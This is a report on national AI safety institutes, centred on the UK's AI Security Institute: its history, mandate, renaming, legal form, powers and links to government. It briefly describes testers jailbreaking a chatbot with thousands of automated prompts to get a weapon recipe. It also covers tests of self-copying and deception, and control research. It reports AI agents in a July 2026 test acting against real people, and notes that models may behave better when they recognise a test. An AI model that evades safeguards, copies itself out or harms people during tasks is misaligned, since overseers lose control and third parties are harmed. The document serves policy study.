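# National AI safety institutes: mandates, staffing and overseas offices, with the UK's institute as the test case

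## What a national AI safety institute is and how Britain's began

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangers to the public and national security. Its staff check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether people could lose control of it, and whether the developer's protections work. They pass the results to ministers and the developer, and publish some. Such an institute usually has no power to regulate.

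Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Both names are abbreviated as AISI. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*, July 2026). The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

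### The basic terms

AISI mostly tests frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets the threshold by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so it rises whenever a better model appears. One frontier model is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

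An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. For instance, AISI has asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The New York Times reported that the attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours and that the models could finish much sooner.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

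Safeguards are protections a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The New York Times described how four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon and got a refusal. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually obtained a list of materials with a step-by-step recipe.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a tester needs no permission to examine it, and the developer cannot recall it if the tester finds something alarming. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found them about as good as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model will match any hacking ability AISI finds in a closed model roughly half a year later,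 whatever safeguards the closed model's developer added.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A regulator sets or enforces rules and can penalise firms that break them. A medicines regulator, for example, can keep a drug off the market. AISI has no such power over AI models, so a company can release a model even after receiving a worrying report from AISI. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe.

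AISI examines commercial products and needs the maker's consent to examine unreleased ones, whereas an intelligence agency gathers information that people mostly want to keep secret. But the two overlap in some ways. AISI works with the national security agencies and keeps a lot of its research private. Its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, was previously a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

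A standards body writes specifications that firms adopt and auditors check. AISI works at an earlier stage, because nobody can write a useful standard for testing a model's biological knowledge until someone has found out which tests measure it. At Bletchley Park, the governments deferred shared testing standards to "due course" because they regarded evaluation as an unsolved technical problem.

Private evaluators are the organisations most similar to a national AI safety institute. One of them, the non-profit ARC Evals, had already tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. AISI's predecessor took it on as a partner in 2023. A government institute also has access to classified knowledge, which some weapons tests require, and a minister answers to Parliament for its work. A good non-profit could do much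 of the same job for tests that don't require classified knowledge.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit with a rather different purpose that Rishi Sunak's government announced in March 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large amounts of data. The government announced the taskforce's funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The money was for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, and the first pilots were due within six months. Safety was part of the plan from the outset, but largely as a way to build trust so that businesses and the public would adopt AI faster.

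The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The New York Times traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting with these three men. Sunak recalled in 2026 that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". His memory three years later is weak evidence of what changed his mind, but the taskforce did change direction within weeks of the meeting.

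The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, shows the change. Hogarth, a technology investor, had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. Ministers now wanted safety research to be a key focus before an international summit that autumn. AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models, including a stake in Anthropic.

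When he arrived, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years' experience. By 7 September, the day it took that name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience. Combined years are a generous measure, because a few senior recruits can greatly increase the total, but hiring within eleven weeks is still fast for a government department. The taskforce also recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and the director of GCHQ.

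Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

A smaller meeting the next day mattered more for the institute. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met ten AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. The agreement gave governments a role in external evaluations of models "developed within their countries", while preserving the responsibilities of the countries where people use the models. This was delicate for Britain because OpenAI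 and Anthropic are American. The agreement was voluntary. According to Bracknell News, Sunak said that binding requirements would probably be necessary at some point, but that speed came first.

The institute opened the same day, 2 November 2023, with Hogarth still as chair. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers asked it to have tests ready for the powerful models they expected in 2024, and announced partnerships with the United States and Singapore. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on their safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that DSIT kept the taskforce's original work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability. The testers therefore no longer had to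 promote the technology they were testing, though both jobs stayed in one department.

### Why ministers wanted their own testers

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) objected that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, which had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". The founding paper added that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results.

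Testing for some national security risks also requires very sensitive knowledge, which ministers thought only governments could apply. Sunak did not want to legislate yet. He thought expertise had to come first, and asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May 2023 that no one in government could get the technology right. Hogarth's report quoted this claim and pointed to the people he had recruited in response.

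The national security argument seems the strongest of these, because a private evaluator cannot easily replace a team with access to classified material. The homework argument supports independent testing, which is not quite the same as government testing, and AISI's design could not fully provide the check it called for. AISI could test a company's unreleased model only if the company handed it over, and could only report the result if it was bad. In May 2026 it still had no regulatory power, and its researchers received no information about how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times. The argument for learning before legislating is reasonable for a year or two, but it doesn't include a way to tell when a government has learned enough.

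Ministers got technical advice that no company had written. When Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

### Timeline to December 2026

The entries for 2024 and 2025 largely follow the dated list of posts that the AI Security Institute keeps on its website.

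- 24 April 2023: the government commits an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 18 June 2023: Ian Hogarth becomes its chair.
- 7 September 2023: it becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit takes place, and the institute opens on the second day.
- 5 February 2024: AISI reports that it has begun pre-deployment testing.
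- 2 April 2024: AISI announces a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute.
- 20 May 2024: AISI publishes its first technical results and, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), announces a San Francisco office.
- 19 November 2024: the British and US institutes publish a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 18 December 2024: they publish a joint test of OpenAI's o1.
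- 14 February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 18 December 2025: AISI presents its first Frontier AI Trends Report.
- April 2026: AISI publishes its findings on Mythos.
- 15 April 2026: Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warn business leaders, as ministers, about AI-assisted attacks.
- 22 July 2026: the government announces AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office.
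- 28 July 2026: AISI discovers that AI agents in a cyber test have acted against real people and organisations; the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* follows on 4 August.
- 9 September 2026: Anthropic has declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.
- 23 September 2026: the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announces her move from chief technology officer.
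- 25 September 2026: the White House wants a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
- 12 October 2026: the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says that AISI will keep its pre-release access, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.
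- 29 November 2026: de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, write as AISI's directors.

### What a founding government has to decide

A government starting an institute now would face the same questions Britain did in 2023, some of which Britain settled deliberately and others by default. It must choose which risks the institute will study, since a team that covers everything from biased outputs to nerve agents needs many kinds of expert. It must also decide whether the institute will only advise, in which case it can open within months, as AISI did, or have the power to compel companies, which needs legislation. The people it most wants to hire already work for AI companies, or easily could, at salaries no civil service pays.

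Access depends on the earlier answers. Without legal powers, the institute has to offer companies something they value, such as skilled testers or knowledge they lack, and they can still refuse. Allies can share the work and the results, but the government has to consider what happens if the country where the companies are based wants to see the models first. It also has to decide whether some staff should work abroad, near the developers and the people it hopes to hire, which costs money and puts them far from the ministers they advise.

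## Setting the mandate: which risks the institute studies

A government uses the mandate to decide which risks its institute will study and which it will leave to others. Britain gave AISI a broad mandate in November 2023 and a narrower one when it renamed the institute in February 2025. Critics said the government was abandoning important work, while ministers said the work would stay the same. AISI's publications suggest that both were partly wrong.

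### The founding mandate

In the founding paper, the UK government gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In its launch announcement the same day, the government promised to prevent surprise, not just minimise it. It named no particular harm in either version, so the mission could cover both a sudden jump in hacking ability and a change in how people form political opinions.

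Evaluation came first among AISI's three functions, and ministers expected the early tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, which are abilities that serve both good and harmful ends. Could a model help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire a weapon?
- **Societal impacts**, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy.
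- **System safety and security**, meaning how well a developer's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- **Loss of control**. Can a model deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to stop it? Testers might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

The second function, research, was for questions that companies and universities could not or did not take up, such as how to check training data for bias and why testers often underestimate what a model can do. The third function was voluntary information exchange. Ministers hoped that AISI could act as a go-between for AI companies, because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell each other. They also considered a way for the public to report harms.

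Ministers ruled out letting AISI determine government regulation or compete with private testing companies. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the Technology Secretary gave another reason for the state to test national security risks itself: private testers might get into legal trouble (Donelan, 2023).

Donelan wrote that both safety and security were in scope. The founding paper defined AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves against attack or theft. By these definitions, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a weapon is a safety problem. Fifteen months later ministers called the same case a security problem, and some of the argument over the new name comes from this change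 in the meaning of "security".

The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its first testing programme in February 2024. Because it had two dozen researchers, it narrowed the list of risks. For misuse, it chose to study only chemical and biological knowledge and cyberattacks. It kept societal impacts as one of its four areas, led by Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

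AISI had also done some work on bias for the Bletchley summit. Researchers had a language model play a friend recommending careers to invented teenagers, and changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers also repeated an academic study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes. These were demonstrations rather than a large research programme, but AISI designed the careers test itself and said it would expand its work on societal impacts.

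### The renaming

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks that AISI would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", which is consistent with that exclusion only if AISI was already doing little work on bias.

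Ten days later Kyle (2025) defended his position in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. This only partly settled who would take over the subject, because neither programme, as he described it, involved testing frontier models for bias before their release.

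Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. This passage kept loss of control in the mandate, but it got much less attention than the one about bias.

The founding paper had already promised that AISI would draw on the defence and national security community, so its ties to security bodies did not begin in Munich. The renaming made them more prominent and added a partner in policing:

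- The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and domestic security, works with AISI's criminal misuse team, which Kyle created in February 2025.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps to assess scientific abilities that could serve both medicine and weapons.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research help with cyber risks.

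The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes how the cyber partnership works. Staff first agree with the two cyber bodies on which AI-assisted attacks could cause serious harm, so that AISI's researchers don't have to guess. They then define the skills a model would need for such attacks and build tests of those skills. By May 2025, AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests.

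AISI studies crime in a similar way. With government partners, it wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. It reworded the requests many times and put them to a variety of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these tests used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would comply rather than how much a criminal would gain.

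The team was slow to start. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the AI Security Institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) dates the recruitment to July, five months after Kyle announced the team.

### The dispute over the new name

Ministers and AISI's chair presented the renaming as a clarification. Kyle said in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth said that the focus "from the start has been on security". But according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak had said in 2023 that AISI would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

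The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, objected to the narrowing. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and praised the fast action on crime. But he complained that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias and had no clear plan for the harms they were leaving out. He said people still needed to understand what AI would do to inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, which describes bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as well-established harms. Kyle cited the same report on loss of control.

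Kyle also wrote that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of it, while Birtwistle said it was out of step with what the public wanted. Neither gave figures. Birtwistle's more practical argument was that, after scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, neglecting bias could turn people against the technology. This ought to have carried some weight with a government that wanted wide adoption of AI.

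Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, expected the partnership with the defence laboratory to draw AISI into the military use of frontier models. She argued that these models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear the systems for defence use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release.

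Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

Others attributed the renaming to American politics. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump. JD Vance, the US Vice President, had just told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and both countries had refused to sign the summit's declaration. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that the United States renamed its own institute that June. The evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing, which fits it well.

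Some critics wanted to move the institute further from safety than Kyle did. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. She thought this would do more for progress than further work on narrow risks. It would also have made the testers responsible for promoting AI again.

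### What AISI studied before and after

The table compares the founding paper with the two programmes that AISI published before and after the renaming.

| Risk | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly unpublished |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime only | Not listed | Separate research area |
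| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, with added work on control and alignment |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Separate research area |
| Wider effects on society | Democracy, trust in institutions | How people use AI | Overreliance, jobs, unstable markets |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |

Bias is the only entry that disappears, and AISI seems to have lost interest in it well before Kyle spoke. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's dated list of its posts, does not mention bias in any title or summary after February 2024. AISI's first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological knowledge, AI agents and safeguards. It still gave bias some attention through outside grants. Meyer reported that it had invited applications on societal harms, including the bias that AI could reinforce in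 transport and emergency services. But AISI's own researchers had largely moved on from bias, which is why Kyle could say that the work would not change.

AISI continued to focus on loss of control after the press release, although Meyer also wrote that it no longer seemed to, which was a reasonable reading of the release. Within a month AISI had published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and in the spring it published a test of whether models can copy themselves. The May agenda had separate sections on control (preventing harm from an AI system even if it tries to cause some) and alignment (making sure it doesn't try). By February 2026 AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen the first 60 projects.

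AISI also studied societal risks, despite the earlier claim that it had dropped them. The May agenda described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the four subjects the new team chose: dependence on AI for critical decisions such as running an energy grid, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and financial markets made unstable by AI agents. AISI's psychologists and social scientists also ran experiments on whether people could resist persuasion, deception and subtler influence by AI. AISI published a large study of chatbots and voters in September 2025, a study in *Science* that December of how AI models persuade people, and a pilot study in February 2026 of how much AI raises productivity at work.

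This work makes up a small share of AISI's posts. AISI filed one of its roughly 25 posts before the renaming under "human influence", and four of about 70 after it. Cyber capabilities, safeguards and control got far more attention throughout. Of the subjects on Birtwistle's list, AISI has studied jobs a little, but its posts show no work on inequality or AI's effect on the environment. Dudfield could count the voter study as work on misinformation, but his question about training data went unanswered.

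Hogarth was therefore mostly right to describe AISI's early work as security work, though some of it was not. Ministers had excluded bias, as the critics said, but the critics misjudged how much else would be excluded. Khlaaf's objection is harder to settle from a list of publications, because she was asking who could influence the tests. AISI's agenda calls it an "independent technical partner" to AI companies, and Khlaaf would probably say that an evaluator cannot be both independent and a partner.

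### How the mandate has grown since

The AI Security Institute's present mission, according to its *About us* page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks. Success at this is easier to check than success at minimising surprise, because officials can say whether they understood a risk in time.

Ministers have meanwhile given AISI more to do. In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI would take a significant role in shaping technical standards, and AISI published its first ideas the same day. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that AISI would propose new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham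 also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to AI companies for independent evaluation.

Loss of control is now the Prime Minister's main concern about AI, largely because of the letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told Burnham that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The founding paper had listed this possibility among the things to track when many people thought it fanciful. If ministers had confined AISI to weapons and crime in 2025, Burnham would have had to get this advice from the companies or from outside researchers.

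### Choosing a mandate for a new institute

The main argument for a narrow mandate is limited staff time. In early 2024 AISI said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and each new subject needs its own experts. A government also gets more for its money from tests that only a government can run, and outsiders can do some of the other work. Academics, for example, had published the study of stereotypes in image generators before AISI repeated it, and they needed no classified information.

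The argument for a broad mandate is that nobody knows which risk will matter most in three years. A broad mandate also leaves the institute with work it can do if companies stop cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's way of working, which depends on voluntary access, has come under threat. Without that access, the institute could still study how voters use chatbots, because it could use models that are already on sale.

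AISI has a wide mission but sensibly chooses its subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it. Bias might well fail the last test, but Kyle excluded it by name, which makes it awkward for researchers to return to the subject if the evidence changes. A new institute would do better to publish its criteria and let its staff apply them.

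Misuse is an easier risk to start with than loss of control. Police and intelligence agencies know how real criminals and terrorists behave, so testers can find out what help such people would need. Testers have less experience to draw on for loss of control, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But loss of control is no longer hypothetical after the incident in AISI's own cyber test in July 2026.

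An institute's name need not determine which risks it studies. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually involves an adversary, and warns that the change of name could come with a dangerous narrowing of focus. AISI's control researchers avoid this narrowing by treating the AI system as the possible adversary, like an employee who might steal secrets. Safety and security work also require some of the same skills. In 2025 AISI's cyber and autonomy teams planned joint tests of whether a model could break into its own developer's systems and copy itself out. A small institute that can afford only one strong team should probably make it a cyber team, because its tests are relevant to both safety and security.

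An institute's mandate can focus on security or consumer harm. A security mandate gives it access to classified knowledge and influential allies in government, and is easier to defend when politicians lose patience with the word "safety". But it also brings secrecy; AISI, for example, left its work on dangerous science out of its published agenda, so outsiders cannot judge its quality. Consumer harm affects many more people today, and researchers who study it can usually publish their findings. AISI wrote in 2025 that chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm.

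Existing regulators can take on much of the consumer side, as long as the government gives the job to a particular body and pays for people who can test models. Programmes that fund remedies for bias are useful, but ministers can't learn from them how biased the newest models are.

### Signs of a bad fit

A mandate is too wide if a company releases an important model and the institute has nothing ready to report on the most serious risks. Earlier signs include ministers announcing teams that have no leader, as happened with criminal misuse, or adding duties without adding people. Researchers may also repeat what universities have already published, or drop long projects whenever a new worry reaches the newspapers. AISI now tests models, funds alignment research, studies crime and society, advises other governments and drafts international standards. Its directors should watch whether advising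 governments and drafting standards take experienced testers away from testing.

A mandate that is too narrow is harder to notice, because institutes don't report on subjects they have stopped studying. One sign is that ministers cannot name the official responsible for monitoring a harm that the institute no longer studies. Meyer asked the British government in February 2025 who would monitor bias and had received no answer by the time he published. Another sign is that researchers set a subject aside because it doesn't fit the institute's name, without first considering how serious the harm is. The clearest sign would be a serious harm from AI that outside researchers had warned about and nobody in government had examined.

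## Choosing the institute's legal form, powers, budget and oversight

Ministers set up AISI as a directorate of DSIT, a division of the department with no legal identity of its own. Parliament has never passed a law establishing the institute. AISI cannot make a company share a model or delay a release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change that.

This form made AISI quick to set up and easy to move. It opened a week after Sunak announced it. Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister and handed AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. In October, AISI's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

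### Who runs AISI and how it advises the Prime Minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct AISI. Ian Hogarth chaired it when it opened and still held the post when ministers renamed it in February 2025. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, had two full-time roles as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, so the Prime Minister took advice from someone who helped to run the tests. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course". If that person comes from outside AISI, the institute will lose its most direct link to the Prime Minister.

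Leung is also Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, a new unit separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. The new taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created in July to bring together Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The UK government asked the AI Taskforce to drive AI strategy and find opportunities for growth and better public services. Roughly, it works out what the government should do about AI models, while AISI finds out what the models can do. Ollie Ilott heads the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

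AISI's directors can also go straight to the Prime Minister, and their November letter got a faster hearing than most advisory bodies get, whatever their legal form. Burnham received it on a Sunday and read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question prime ministers (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The government moved AISI because it thought AI needed "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* quotes two industry bodies, TechUK and the Startup Coalition, which warned that breaking up DSIT's work, including AISI, "would slow momentum". In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop added that such changes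 can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also noted that the AI minister, previously supported by one department, now had responsibilities in two. These are good objections to abolishing DSIT, but they apply less to AISI, which moved closer to the person it advises.

### Four possible designs

A new institute can be a unit in a ministry, an independent body with its own Act of Parliament, a regulator or part of a security agency.

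A unit can sit inside a ministry without being wholly under its control. DSIT's last annual report (2026) listed two parts of the department as "functionally independent": the Government Office for Science, which the government's chief scientific adviser leads, and a committee of experts on regulation. AISI was not listed, though ministers could probably have given it the same status without going to Parliament. A government that wants to set up an institute quickly should consider this option.

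The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research, is an independent body of the second type. It presents its own report and accounts to Parliament under the Act that set it up in 2022, as ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows. A prime minister who wanted to abolish it would have to change the law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI a similar body, "independent, technical and non-regulatory" and at arm's length from ministers. AISI would develop the science of evaluation, promote common international standards for safety tools and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. This independence would protect AISI from ministers, but would not by itself give it access to developers' models.

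ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI, wants AISI to become a regulator that enforces safety standards and licenses companies whose models exceed set thresholds of computing power and general ability. The European Union's AI Office is the nearest existing example. A regulator has the greatest legal reach, but it must be able to defend its decisions in court, which is difficult when the tests are new and experts disagree about what the results mean.

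The fourth design resembles the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its staff already have security clearance and can work with secret intelligence. But such an agency finds it harder to publish, and foreign companies might hesitate to hand an unreleased product to a spy service.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Secrecy | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry, like AISI | Days to months | Low, since ministers can move or close it | Moderate; it can publish, and can do classified work with partners | None without a new law |
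| Independent body with its own Act, like ARIA | A year or more | High, since only Parliament can abolish it | Low; classified work needs special arrangements | Only what the Act gives it |
| Regulator with testing powers | Slowest, because it needs an Act and then detailed rules | High if the Act protects it from ministers | Moderate; it must explain decisions but protect trade secrets | Can demand models and block releases |
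| Unit in a security agency | Months | High from companies, low from government | High | Little over commercial products |

Britain's choice was reasonable in 2023 but looks less so three years later, because AISI has since shown that it can do the work and ministers have had time to protect it and give it legal rights.

### Promoting AI and examining it

A department that wants AI companies to invest has a reason to avoid upsetting them. If it also employs the people who test their products, it may go easy on the companies, even if nobody intends it. This risk, that a public body comes to serve the industry it examines, is called capture.

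DSIT was responsible for both promoting AI and testing it. Its permanent secretary's review of the year to March 2026 lists, in the same paragraph, a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI, the first AI Growth Zones, meant to attract investment, and AISI's tests of more than 30 advanced models. Leung worked on both sides. When she stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building up AISI and establishing Growth Zones.

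The July reorganisation only partly separated the two jobs. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, the Sovereign AI Fund went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so AISI no longer shares a department with the people who invest in AI companies. But the Cabinet Office is now responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI, and Narayan is a minister in both departments. An AISI report that a popular model leaks confidential data would be unwelcome to colleagues who had just bought that model.

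Company funding is a more direct risk. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and the companies are giving credits, which cost them little to supply, rather than cash. Even so, the government will find it harder to be strict with two companies that support one of its laboratories on this scale.

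None of this has obviously silenced AISI. A captured body would be unlikely to write the kind of warning that its directors gave Burnham in November, although the warning was about AI development in general and did not criticise a particular product. A founding government should look for less obvious signs of capture, such as reports published only after a launch, or findings that become milder after the company has read them.

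### The argument over legal powers

The Conservative government that founded AISI said it would legislate on AI only if existing protections were inadequate, existing legal powers were insufficient, and ministers doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes these conditions and compares them to saying "mañana" (tomorrow).

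In 2024 the House of Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, because refusal would break the agreement companies had made at Bletchley Park.

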